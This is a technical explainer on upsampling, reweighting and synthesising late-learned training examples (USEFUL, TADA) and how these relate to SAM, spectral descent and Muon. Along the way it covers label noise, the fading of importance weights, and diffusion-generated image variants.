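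### A data change that reproduces one step of SAM

If an optimiser improves a model by raising the slow feature's share of the gradient, a change to the data might do the same. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for SAM. For some k, if we multiply the slow feature's strength by k in every example, a GD step on the changed data has the same direction as a SAM step on the original data.

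The factor follows from the formulas above. The slow feature's gradient contains β_d³, so raising its strength by a factor of k multiplies the ratio of the slow gradient to the fast one by k³. SAM multiplies the same ratio by the square of the slow feature's bracket divided by the fast feature's. Setting the two equal gives

k = [(1 − 3ρ_t·β_d³·a_d)/(1 − 3ρ_t·α·β_e³·a_e)]^(2/3)

In the example with both alignments at 0.1, SAM multiplies the ratio by 1.56, so k is about 1.16. Making the slow feature about 16% stronger would have the same effect on that step as switching from GD to SAM.

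Nguyen, Li and colleagues reprint the formula without the 3s and the α, and with β_d³ in the denominator where β_e³ should be. The 2024 formula is the correct one, because the reprinted version gives k = 1 whenever the two alignments are equal. SAM and GD would then step in the same direction, and the example shows that they don't. The 2025 paper also describes k as the factor by which SAM increases the slow feature's normalised gradient, but in the derivation k is the change in strength, and the ratio of the gradients changes by a factor of k³.

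The theorem applies to one step early in training, when noise is small enough to ignore, and guarantees a match in the step's direction but not its length. The value of k also changes as the network learns. If the fast alignment in the example grows to 0.5 while the slow one stays at 0.1, k falls from 1.16 to 1.03. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adjusting the data repeatedly during training would work best.

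The derivation is also limited because it follows a single filter. Filters with different alignments have different values of k, but a dataset can have only one strength for the slow feature. With 40 filters, as in the synthetic experiment, no single k would generally make the whole GD step point in the same direction as the SAM step.

### From stronger features to more copies

There is no simple way to strengthen a feature in a collection of photographs, so Nguyen and colleagues' practical method duplicates the late-learned examples instead. This changes how often features appear but not how strong they are. In their patch model, every example already contains the slow feature, so duplication can only make the fast feature less frequent.

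With α = 0.9, including each example that lacks the fast feature twice turns every 100 examples into 110, of which 90 contain the feature. This lowers α to 0.82. The fast feature's advantage in the gradient falls from about 112 to 102, the same effect as making the slow feature 3% stronger. If each example without the fast feature appears m times, the advantage is divided by α + m·(1 − α). Each would have to appear six or seven times to match the SAM step with k = 1.16, slightly less than twice to match the later step with k = 1.03, and 71 times to match the doubling of β_d in the synthetic experiment.

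Doubling the examples that lack the fast feature has a larger effect once the network has fitted that feature. These examples then supply almost all of the remaining gradient, and doubling raises their share of the dataset from 10% to 18%, so the slow feature's gradient becomes about 1.8 times as large. This increase may well be how duplication helps in practice, but it happens after the period the theorem covers. Doubling also makes the gradient along each copied example's noise 1.8 times as large.

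The theorem fits duplication much better in Nguyen, Li and colleagues' variant of the model, where each example contains either the fast feature or the slow one. Copying the late-learned examples then makes the slow feature more frequent, and showing each of them m times divides the fast feature's advantage by exactly m. Strengthening the slow feature by a factor of k has the same effect as showing each of these examples k³ times. Matching the SAM step in the example would take only about 1.6 appearances per example, so doubling would go slightly too far.

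How well doubling substitutes for SAM thus depends on how much the late-learned examples have in common with the rest. Real images probably fall between the two models. For example, a photograph of a half-hidden car shares some useful features with clear photographs of cars but lacks others. The theorem gives a reason to expect duplication to make training more like SAM, but the choice of two copies is based on experiments.

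### Balancing the classes compared with spectral descent

A data change and an optimiser change are easier to compare in the linear model, where classes differ only in frequency. In the earlier example, the class frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Giving each example of the second class a weight of about 1.67 and each example of the third a weight of 2.5 balances the dataset, so that every class supplies a third of the total. The formulas give the number of steps that the model's weight for each class needs to reach 90% of its final value.

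| Method | Steps to 90%, from commonest to rarest class | Rarest divided by commonest | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, original data | 368, 542, 708 | 1.9 | 0.80, 0.71, 0.62 |
| GD, balanced data | 502, 502, 502 | 1.0 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 |
| Spectral descent, original data | 72, 64, 55 | 0.8 | 0.80, 0.71, 0.62 |

Only the ratios, not the step counts, are comparable between GD and spectral descent, because η means something different in each. Balancing removes the rare class's delay entirely. Under spectral descent, the rare class finishes first, but only because its weight has a shorter distance to travel.

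For much of training, GD on balanced data and spectral descent on the original data take the model through exactly the same weights, though in different numbers of steps. Both raise all three weights together from zero. The match ends when the weight for the rarest class stops at 0.62 under spectral descent, while GD continues to raise all three towards 0.73. This match is stronger than the one between SAM and a change in feature strength, since it lasts for many steps and involves all the weights.

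After 0.62, spectral descent and balancing follow different paths. Spectral descent ends where GD on the original data would have ended, while balancing leads to a different solution. No choice of class frequencies avoids this in the linear model, because changing a class's frequency to alter its learning speed also changes its final weight.

Balancing moves the end point of this linear model's training, which raises the final loss by about 3% on the original distribution and lowers it by about 3% on a distribution with equal classes. Copying examples leaves zero-error solutions unchanged, but this model has none because noise prevents it from fitting every example. A large network that can fit all its training data may avoid the increase in loss.

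In the associative memory, balancing the facts would not make GD as fast as Muon. If every fact has the same frequency, all the nonzero singular values of the gradient are equal, so GD and Muon step in the same direction. But GD's steps still shrink as the loss falls. From Li and colleagues' formula, GD's total loss is proportional to K/t whatever the frequencies are, whereas Muon's loss falls exponentially. Balancing the facts would therefore spread GD's loss evenly among them without reducing the total any faster.

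Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two approaches on the coloured digits described earlier. They reweighted the loss to give the rare combinations of digit and colour more influence, and trained with normalised GD with momentum. Accuracy on the common and rare combinations then rose at the same rate. Very early in training, this method did better than Muon with the ordinary loss, and combining Muon with the reweighted loss strengthened the effect. Muon alone had a weaker effect but, unlike reweighting, didn't require knowing which group each image belonged to.

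## How to find the examples that are learned late

Most datasets, unlike the coloured digits, do not record which features each example contains. Nguyen and colleagues' USEFUL method infers this from early training. They train a network for a few epochs, pick out the examples it does not yet fit well, and assume that these lack fast-learned features.

### Clustering the network's outputs

The selection has four steps.

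1. Train the network in the ordinary way for t epochs. Nguyen and colleagues call t the separating epoch.
2. Within each class, collect the network's output for every training image. On CIFAR-10, an output is a list of ten numbers, one score per class.
3. Divide the outputs of each class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from two centres, assigns every output to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
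4. Select the cluster with the higher average loss.

Training then restarts from the initial weights, with the selected examples duplicated in the dataset. K-means runs on each class separately, so the method cannot simply select all the images of the hardest classes.

The patch model shows why the outputs separate early. Once a filter's alignment with the fast feature reaches about 1/β_e, that filter adds β_e³·(1/β_e)³ = 1 to the output of every positive example that contains the feature, while the slow feature still adds almost nothing. Apart from noise, outputs in the positive class are therefore near 1 for examples with the fast feature and near 0 for examples without it, which gives losses of about 0.31 and 0.69.

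In this two-class model, the output is a single number, and the loss falls steadily as that number rises. Clustering the outputs with k-means therefore splits the examples at a loss threshold, so the theory supports selecting examples by loss as much as by clustering. With ten classes, the outputs contain more information than the loss. Two images of dogs can have the same loss even though the network confuses one with a cat and the other with a truck.

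Nguyen and colleagues also have practical reasons for clustering. An example's loss can oscillate during training, which makes a good cut-off hard to find. A network that has only partly learned a fast feature may also misclassify examples that contain it, so misclassification doesn't reliably show that an example lacks the feature.

### Choosing the separating epoch

The outputs separate only partway through training. They look alike at the start, when the network has learned neither feature, and again late in training, when it fits nearly every example. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best time to cluster them is when the training error stops falling quickly, a sign that the network has learned the fast features. The table gives the epoch, out of 200, that they used for each dataset and the approximate share of images that the clustering selected.

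| Dataset | Classes | Separating epoch | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 30% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 4 | 45% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 11 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10 | 60% |

The selection run takes only 2% to 10% of the epochs of a normal run. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the epoch by trying six candidates on each of the two CIFAR datasets and keeping the best. The rule about the training error describes the best epochs they found, and they did not test whether it could be used to choose the epoch in advance. Repeating the search takes six full training runs, which is more compute than switching to SAM requires, although SAM also has a setting to tune.

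### What the selected images are like

K-means always returns two clusters, even if the data has no natural division. On Tiny-ImageNet, most images are labelled "late-learned", so "late" only means later than the rest of the class.

The clusters differ in their forgetting scores, which count how often the network misclassifies an image after classifying it correctly. On CIFAR-100, the average score was 10 in the fast-learned cluster and 17 in the slow-learned one, a smaller difference than the CIFAR-10 difference described earlier. The two clusters' scores overlap considerably, since the gap between the averages is about 1.4 times the typical spread within a cluster on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 times on CIFAR-100.

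On average, the network first classified the slow-learned CIFAR-10 images correctly well before the selection at epoch 8. Most of the selected images are therefore ones that the network gets right at some epochs and wrong at others, rather than ones it has never got right.

In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the slow-learned images are harder to recognise by eye. The object is small or partly outside the picture, whereas the fast-learned images show the whole object clearly. The slow-learned images may well lack a fast-learned feature, but some may contain too little information to identify the object.

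### Clustering compared with simpler rules

Nguyen and colleagues compared clustering with two simpler rules applied at the same epoch. One selects the misclassified examples, as *Just Train Twice* does, and the other selects every example whose loss is above the median. Nguyen, Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, adding four synthetic variants of each selected image instead of one copy. The table gives the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, trained with SGD.

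| Selection rule | CIFAR-10, one copy | CIFAR-100, one copy | CIFAR-10, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 5.27% | 23.49% | 4.77% |
| Misclassified | 4.98% | 23.86% | 4.87% |
| Clustering | 4.79% | 22.58% | 4.42% |

Clustering had the lowest error each time. On CIFAR-10, the median cut gave a higher error than the 5.07% from training on the unchanged data. But the median cut selects half of the images and clustering selected only 30%, so the gap between them may come partly from how many images were copied, not just which ones. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer test because both rules select about half of the images, and clustering's error was still 0.9 points lower.

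The evidence for clustering over misclassification is weaker for plain copies on CIFAR-10, where the difference is 0.19 points and results under the misclassification rule varied between runs by about 0.17. The difference is much clearer with synthetic variants. Both comparisons come from the same research group.

### Loss trajectories for language models

Clustering outputs would be awkward for a language model, because it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues cluster losses instead. They reason that the loss on a text drops as soon as the model learns any one feature that helps predict it, such as a familiar phrase or template.

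They fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, for a third of an epoch on MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They saved the model five times during training and computed the loss on every example each time. An example's five losses form its loss trajectory. They grouped the examples into two clusters by trajectory and used the cluster with the higher average loss, about 38% of the data, to train models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights.

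An example's full loss trajectory can show that it was learned late when its last loss alone would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average loss trajectory is 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 in the easy cluster and 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 in the hard one. An example with losses of 2.6, 2.4, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8 is closer to the hard cluster over the whole trajectory, although its last loss is closer to the easy one.

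The idea of using a small model this way comes from *SmallToLarge (S2L)* by Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), from the same group. To shrink a dataset, they drew equal numbers of examples from each cluster of trajectories. Examples that shared a cluster on Pythia-70M also had similar trajectories on a model 40 times larger, although the trend within a cluster sometimes differed between the two models. That matters little for drawing a balanced sample, but upsampling also requires the cluster with the higher loss on the small model to be the one that the large model learns late. Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar trajectories have similar gradients on the large model, but the proof assumes that each example's losses are similar on both models.

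Gangavarapu and colleagues tested the small proxy, Pythia-70M, on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 56.5% without upsampling, 57.3% with Pythia-70M and 58.0% with Phi-2 as its own proxy. The small proxy gave only about half the gain and selected 28% fewer examples, though the researchers call the two proxies comparable.

Their main results list 58.0% as the average for clusters from Pythia-70M. But the six scores in that average are within 0.1 points of those from the run that used Phi-2 as its own proxy, so the smaller gain is probably the correct one for Pythia-70M.

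Further tests varied which examples to copy. The number of copies was the same for the random, easy and hard examples.

| Examples copied | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 28.2% | 56.5% |
| Random | 54.2% | 28.3% | not tested |
| Easy | 53.0% | 26.6% | not tested |
| Hard, by whole trajectory | 55.7% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| Hard, by last loss only | 56.0% | 30.1% | 56.9% |

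Copying random examples made almost no difference and copying easy ones did harm, so the gain does not come from longer training. If the selected examples were mostly errors or noise, copying them should have helped less than copying random ones. On images too, USEFUL did considerably better than random copying. These comparisons are good evidence that giving the selected examples more weight helps on these datasets, though they do not show that slow-learned features are the reason.

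Gangavarapu and colleagues conclude that whole trajectories work better than the last loss, but their averages support this only for Phi-2. For the other two models, the last loss did slightly better. The advantage for Phi-2 shrinks from 1.1 to 0.4 points if the correct figure for the small proxy is 57.3%. Accuracy showed no clear trend across trajectories of 5, 10 and 15 checkpoints, which covered up to a full epoch, and the share of hard examples ranged from 38% to 44%.

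### Wrong labels also produce late learning

All these methods assume that late-learned examples contain useful features. But a network is also slow to fit mislabelled examples, because their features point to a different class. In the patch model, a mislabelled example with the fast feature has an output near −1 although its label is +1. Its loss is about 1.31, well above the 0.69 for a correctly labelled example without the feature.

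Suppose that 90% of examples contain the fast feature and 10% of labels are wrong. The outputs in each class then form three groups, with 81% near the correct value of 1, 10% near 0 and 9% near −1. K-means puts the last two groups together, so the selected cluster would hold 19% of the class, and slightly more than half of that cluster would be mislabelled.

Experiments on real images confirm that networks learn mislabelled examples late. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) changed some CIFAR-10 labels and tracked training accuracy on those images. Accuracy fell at first, as the network learned the true classes, and later climbed to 100% as the network memorised the wrong labels.

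*LiLAW* (2025) measured how well difficulty scores detect wrong labels on CIFAR-100 when half of the labels are wrong. One score, EL2N, is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, so it behaves much like the loss. At epoch 3, it ranked a random mislabelled image as harder than a random correct one 92% of the time. By epoch 10, this had dropped to 76%. Forgetting scores were no better than chance at epoch 3, when the network had hardly had time to forget anything.

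Early loss is therefore a good detector of wrong labels when there are many of them, and researchers have long used it this way. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes methods that keep only examples with a small early loss, and notes that these tend to be easier. Such methods discard roughly the same examples that USEFUL would copy.

Wrong labels also weaken the analogy with SAM. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) argues that SAM is robust because it learns more of the correctly labelled examples before the mislabelled ones. Copying a cluster full of wrong labels would instead push the model to learn mislabelled examples earlier.

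How much it matters that the method selects mislabelled examples depends on how many labels are wrong. If 1% are wrong, and the method selects all of those plus 30% of the rest, only about 3% of the selected examples are mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues assume clean data, but they also tested USEFUL on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped at random. They combined it with MixUp, which trains on pairs of images blended together, with their labels blended in the same proportion, and makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

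With SGD, USEFUL lowered the test error from 7.20% to 6.64% at the lower noise level and from 9.26% to 8.88% at the higher one. With SAM, it lowered the error from 5.15% to 4.75% and from 6.08% to 5.82%. For both optimisers, the gain shrank by about a third when the noise doubled.

These gains are surprising if the clustering selects most of the mislabelled images. If it selected all of them and 30% of the rest, copying the selected images would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 15%, or from 20% to 28%. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many mislabelled images it selected. Every run also used MixUp, so it is unclear whether USEFUL would help without that protection.

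### Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering a dataset first and applying USEFUL to what remains. A filter based on early loss would remove hard examples along with mislabelled ones, so the filter has to tell the two apart.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, show why this is difficult. They followed the entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network is unsure, and found nearly identical curves for a mislabelled skin image and a hard but correctly labelled one. What differed was whether the predictions agreed with the label. For hard images they disagreed at first and agreed later, while for mislabelled images they mostly kept disagreeing. The proposed score adds up the entropy H_t over all epochs, with a sign:

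score = Σ_t s_t·H_t, where s_t is +1 if the prediction at epoch t matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

Mislabelled images tend to have strongly negative scores. Li, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of skin images to classes that a network easily confuses with the true ones. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that were really wrong. The full score reached an F1 of 47.8%, compared with 35.3% without the sign and 37.0% with the sign but only one epoch from the middle of training. A single snapshot, which is all that USEFUL uses, is therefore a poor basis for this distinction. Even the full score made many mistakes, and it required 150 epochs of training. On CIFAR-100 images with real annotators' mistakes, it reached 81.4%, against 79.2% for the next best method.

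*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also relies on change over time. It tracks the gap between the network's confidence in the given label and its confidence in each of the other classes. A steadily growing gap suggests that the label is correct, even if the loss is still high.

A search among the late-learned examples will miss some mislabelled ones. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that networks fit some wrong labels early, and that these are the most harmful. From the start of training, the network represents such images as closer to the wrong class than to the true one. USEFUL would probably leave them in the fast-learned cluster and not copy them, so the wrong labels it does copy may be the less harmful ones.

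Hard examples can harm a language model's performance even when their labels are right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied training on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, and found that the most difficult pairs lowered performance. Swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, although it should have if wrong labels were the cause.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found the opposite with GRPO, a method in which a model generates several answers to each problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. Models trained on the hardest problems were ahead of all others less than a third of the way through training. The model learns from a problem only when some of its answers score higher than others, so it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

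## Duplicating, reweighting or synthesising the examples learned late

After selecting the late-learned examples, one can copy them, multiply their loss or add altered versions of them. Each option gives the slow-learned features a larger share of the gradient, but the options differ in how much they push the network to memorise the selected examples.

### Two copies or twice the loss

Suppose that a selection contains M of the N training examples. Let C be the sum of the gradients of the selected examples and A the sum of all the others. If each selected example appears k times, the average gradient is

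(A + k·C)/(N + (k − 1)·M)

Multiplying the loss of the selected examples by k instead gives

(A + k·C)/N

Copying the selected examples and doubling their loss give gradients that point in the same direction, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would follow the same path either way. On CIFAR-10, where USEFUL selects about 30% of the images, doubling the loss makes each step 1.3 times as large as copying does, but copying takes 1.3 times as many steps per epoch. The gradient updates therefore add up to about the same total over a whole run. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, acts 1.3 times as often with copies.

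Copying the selected cluster and doubling its loss also differ under SGD. Copying raises the average number of images from the cluster in a batch of 128 from about 38 to about 59, while doubling the loss leaves it at 38. ResNets rescale the outputs of their layers using averages over the batch (batch normalisation), and only copying changes these averages.

Random augmentation may matter more to the difference between copying and reweighting. Nguyen and colleagues crop and flip each image at random every time it enters a batch. A copied image therefore contributes two gradients per epoch from different crops, while a reweighted image contributes one gradient that counts double. If cropping and flipping give an image's gradient a variance of v, the image's total contribution over an epoch has a variance of 2v with copies and 4v with a doubled loss.

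The network also trains on more versions of an image when it is copied than when it is reweighted. The usual crops for CIFAR shift an image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 162 versions including flips. Over 200 epochs, a copied image would appear in about 92% of these versions and a reweighted image in about 71%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on the same selected images. The table gives the test error, with the spread over three runs.

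| Optimiser and dataset | One extra copy | Doubled loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, CIFAR-10 | 4.79% ± 0.05 | 5.33% ± 0.09 |
| SAM, CIFAR-10 | 4.04% ± 0.06 | 4.28% ± 0.02 |
| SGD, CIFAR-100 | 22.58% ± 0.08 | 26.70% ± 3.25 |
| SAM, CIFAR-100 | 20.40% ± 0.36 | 21.75% ± 0.25 |

Copying the late-learned examples worked better than doubling their loss in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, doubling the loss was worse than leaving the data unchanged, which gave an error of 5.07% with SGD and 4.23% with SAM. The gap between copying and doubling for SGD on CIFAR-100 is unreliable because results varied widely across the runs with doubled loss.

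The larger steps may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found in a separate test that raising the learning rate above its standard value increased the error. Doubling the loss of 30% of the images similarly raises the average step. A fairer comparison would divide the weights by their average to keep the overall step size the same. The result is a good reason to prefer copies in this training set-up, but it does not show which difference between the two methods is responsible.

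### Why the effect of weights can fade

Copies and weights can both lose their effect if training goes on long enough. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. Let m = y·f(x) be an example's margin, which is positive when the network's answer is right. For large m the loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by k gives

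k·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log k))

A weight of k therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log k, which is 0.69 for k = 2. This reduction matters when margins are near 1 but hardly matters once they have grown to 20.

For instance, take a positive example at x = 1, a negative one at x = −1 and the model f(x) = w·x + b. If the positive example has a weight of 2 and the loss is exp(−m), GD brings b to about 0.35 while w keeps growing. The boundary between the classes is at −b/w, which is −0.07 when w = 5, −0.035 when w = 10 and −0.017 when w = 20. It slowly approaches 0, the maximum-margin solution, which is where it would also have gone without reweighting. Because w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, halving the remaining shift requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

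Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for linear models on any data that a linear boundary can separate. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

(log n + D + M)/(γ·log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest possible margin and M is now a bound on the weights. D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set that puts all the weight on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights affect only the speed of convergence, and the best ones emphasise the examples hardest to separate. If late-learned examples lie close to the boundary, giving them more weight should bring the model to the same solution sooner.

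Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for nonlinear networks. They assume a network without bias terms and a vanishingly small penalty on large network weights, and show that the best solution has the maximum margin however the examples are weighted. They do not prove that training finds this solution.

The experiments that prompted this theory used practical networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test labels on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on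 78%. The effect faded even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit every label.

Duplicating examples does not avoid this limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it, and that repeating an example does not move the maximum-margin boundary. New examples can move it, because the boundary depends on where the examples lie, not how often each appears. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class changed the network's predictions, and that reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Synthetic variants of an image are new examples, so their effect need not fade in this way.

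### How to keep the weights effective

A penalty on large weights stops the margins from growing without limit. In the two-point example, if the penalty holds w at 5, the boundary stays at −0.07. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that such a penalty preserves some of the effect of reweighting in real networks. They object that the strength of the effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which practitioners choose for other reasons. Batch normalisation also preserved some of the effect, though they could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and does not penalise large weights, did not preserve the effect.

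Another remedy is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the usual losses and replace it with one that shrinks like 1/m^α, where m is the margin. Multiplying this loss by k is the same as dividing the margin by k^(1/α), so the effect of the weight does not disappear when all the margins grow together. With α = 1 and a weight of 2, the boundary in the two-point example settles at about −0.115 and does not move with further training.

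They analysed this loss on data where one class is τ times as common as the other in training, but the two are equally common at test time. The maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of the test examples there. With their loss and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, the error goes to zero as the dataset grows. In experiments with neural networks, their loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% compared with reweighted cross-entropy, the usual extension of the logistic loss to several classes.

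Those experiments aimed for a lasting shift of the boundary because their test data had a different composition from the training data. Such a shift could lower in-distribution accuracy, since the original training data already have the right composition.

One can also stop training before the effect of reweighting fades. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains what reweighting does before then. In its setup, half of the classes have R times as many examples as the other half, and the model learns a free vector for every training example together with a linear classifier, using a squared loss. The model first learns to tell the common classes from each other, then the common from the rare, and finally the rare classes from each other.

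Without class weights, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. When each class is weighted by the inverse square root of its frequency, the slowest distinction takes at most √2 times as long as the fastest. For R = 10, the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.13, and for R = 100 from 10 to 1.29. Both versions reach the same solution because the model can fit all the labels exactly, but in the linear model with noise described earlier, balancing the classes changed the final weights.

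Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same pattern in a small convolutional network trained on 100 images each of two digits and ten each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network began to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183, whereas with reweighting it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. Their theory covers only the fit to the training data, so it explains why reweighting makes learning more even but doesn't show whether this improves test accuracy.

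### What fading means for a run of 200 epochs

Nguyen and colleagues train for 200 epochs, far from the limit that the theory describes. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, so if gradients stayed the same size, the second half of training would move the network's parameters only about as far as five or six epochs at the initial rate. They also use weight decay and batch normalisation. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, and importance weighting still affected a ResNet with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs.

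The difference in test error between the original and the upsampled data therefore does not contradict the theory. Copies may also have a lasting effect by changing which features the network learns early, even if their direct effect on the decision boundary fades later. The linear theory cannot rule this out, because a linear model does not learn features.

Fading does not explain why doubling the loss did worse than copying, since it weakens both. It is also unlikely to matter much in short fine-tuning runs. Byrd and Lipton note that practitioners usually fine-tune BERT, an early transformer language model, for three or four epochs, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Fading is a more serious problem for group weights, which aim to correct a spurious correlation, because training often continues until the network fits every example.

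### Why more copies stop helping

Adding four extra copies of each late-learned example may not help more than adding one. Nguyen, Li and colleagues give a reason for this using their variant of the patch model, in which each example contains either the fast or the slow feature. They compare showing each late-learned example k times with showing it once alongside k − 1 synthetic versions that have the same feature but new noise.

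Copying each example k times and using k synthetic versions of it both multiply the slow feature's gradient by k, apart from a common factor for the larger dataset. Copying also multiplies the gradient along each example's noise by k, because the same noise appears k times. With synthetic versions, each noise patch appears only once, so the gradient along it does not increase.

The earlier synthetic experiment had 1,000 examples without the fast feature, and the slow feature's gradient from them was about 12 times the gradient from a single example's noise. This ratio would still be 12 with five copies of each example, but would rise to about 58 with the original and four synthetic versions of each.

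The noise in the synthetic versions can be somewhat stronger than the original noise. Nguyen, Li and colleagues prove that, early in training, synthetic images still lead to less noise learning on average if a measure of their noise is less than k + 1 times that of real images. This measure grows with the fourth power of the noise's length, so at equal alignment the synthetic noise could be only about 32% longer for k = 2 and 57% longer for k = 5.

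Their other theoretical argument against copies concerns the randomness of SGD. When two copies of an image fall into the same batch, the batch contains less independent information. For a batch of B examples and a selected share of 1 − α, the bound on the variance of the batch's gradient rises by a factor of

1 + [k(k − 1)(1 − α)/(α + k(1 − α))²]·(B/N)

In practice this increase is negligible. With a batch size of 128 and 30% of the 50,000 images selected, it is about 0.1% for k = 2 and 0.3% for k = 5. Nguyen, Li and colleagues measured a lower gradient variance with synthetic images than with copies throughout training, especially after the learning rate cuts. But that difference must come mostly from how much the gradients of individual images vary, which the theorem does not determine.

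The table shows how the test error of a ResNet-18 trained with SGD changed with k. Training on the unchanged CIFAR-10 data gave 5.07%.

| Dataset and added images | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, copies | 4.79% | 5.01% | 5.04% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 4.57% | 4.52% | 4.45% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 21.13% | 21.27% | 20.26% | 20.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic | 32.90% | 30.88% | 30.64% | 31.28% |

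Copying worked best with k = 2. Larger values removed most of the gain, but the network still did no worse than one trained on the original data. The warning by Nguyen, Li and colleagues that extra copies can significantly harm performance is therefore too strong for this dataset. Synthetic images worked best with k = 5 on the two CIFAR datasets and k = 4 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the first synthetic version of each image accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement.

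The 2024 paper instead attributed the limit on copies to a larger k moving the training data too far from the test distribution. The synthetic results count against this, because with k = 5, versions of the selected images make up about 68% of the CIFAR-10 training set whether they are copies or synthetic, yet the error falls only with synthetic ones. Memorisation of repeated noise fits these results better, but the theory exaggerates how alike the copies are, since random cropping and flipping already change each one a little.

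### Making a variant with a diffusion model

To put this idea into practice, Nguyen, Li and colleagues need images that keep the slow-learned features and change everything else. Their method, TADA, makes them with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. It selects images by clustering, as USEFUL does, and starts by mixing each selected image x with random noise ε:

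x_noisy = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε

The number a sets how much of the original image remains. With a = 0.36, for example, each pixel keeps 0.6 of its original value and receives noise of size 0.8. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by a short text such as "a photo of a dog". The new image joins the training set with the original's label, and training restarts from the beginning.

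Because the process starts from a real image, the result resembles it. In one published example, a bird keeps its pose and position, but its neck changes colour. Under the theory, the pose would be a feature and the colour would be noise. But the diffusion model determines what changes, and neck colour may be what identifies some species.

Synthetic images generated from pure noise, with only the text as a guide, made the ResNet-18 less accurate on CIFAR-10 than it was without them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues explain that such images do not strengthen the slow-learned features. This is plausible, since a prompt for a photo of a dog is likely to produce a typical dog, while the selected photographs tend to show small or partly hidden ones.

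The number of denoising steps determines how far a variant departs from its original. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with one variant per selected image. FID measures how much a set of synthetic images differs statistically from the real ones.

| Denoising steps | FID | Test error, SGD | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.94% | 4.03% |
| 30 | 7.5 | 4.83% | 3.79% |
| 40 | 8.5 | 4.73% | 3.92% |
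| 50 | 10.7 | 4.56% | 3.69% |
| 60 | 13.3 | 4.68% | 3.72% |
| 70 | 17.5 | 4.91% | 3.84% |
| 100 | 47.4 | 4.99% | 4.28% |

Fifty steps gave the lowest error with both optimisers, so the most realistic images were not the most useful. Nguyen, Li and colleagues suggest that variants made with fewer steps repeat too much of the original noise, while those made with more steps add too much new noise.

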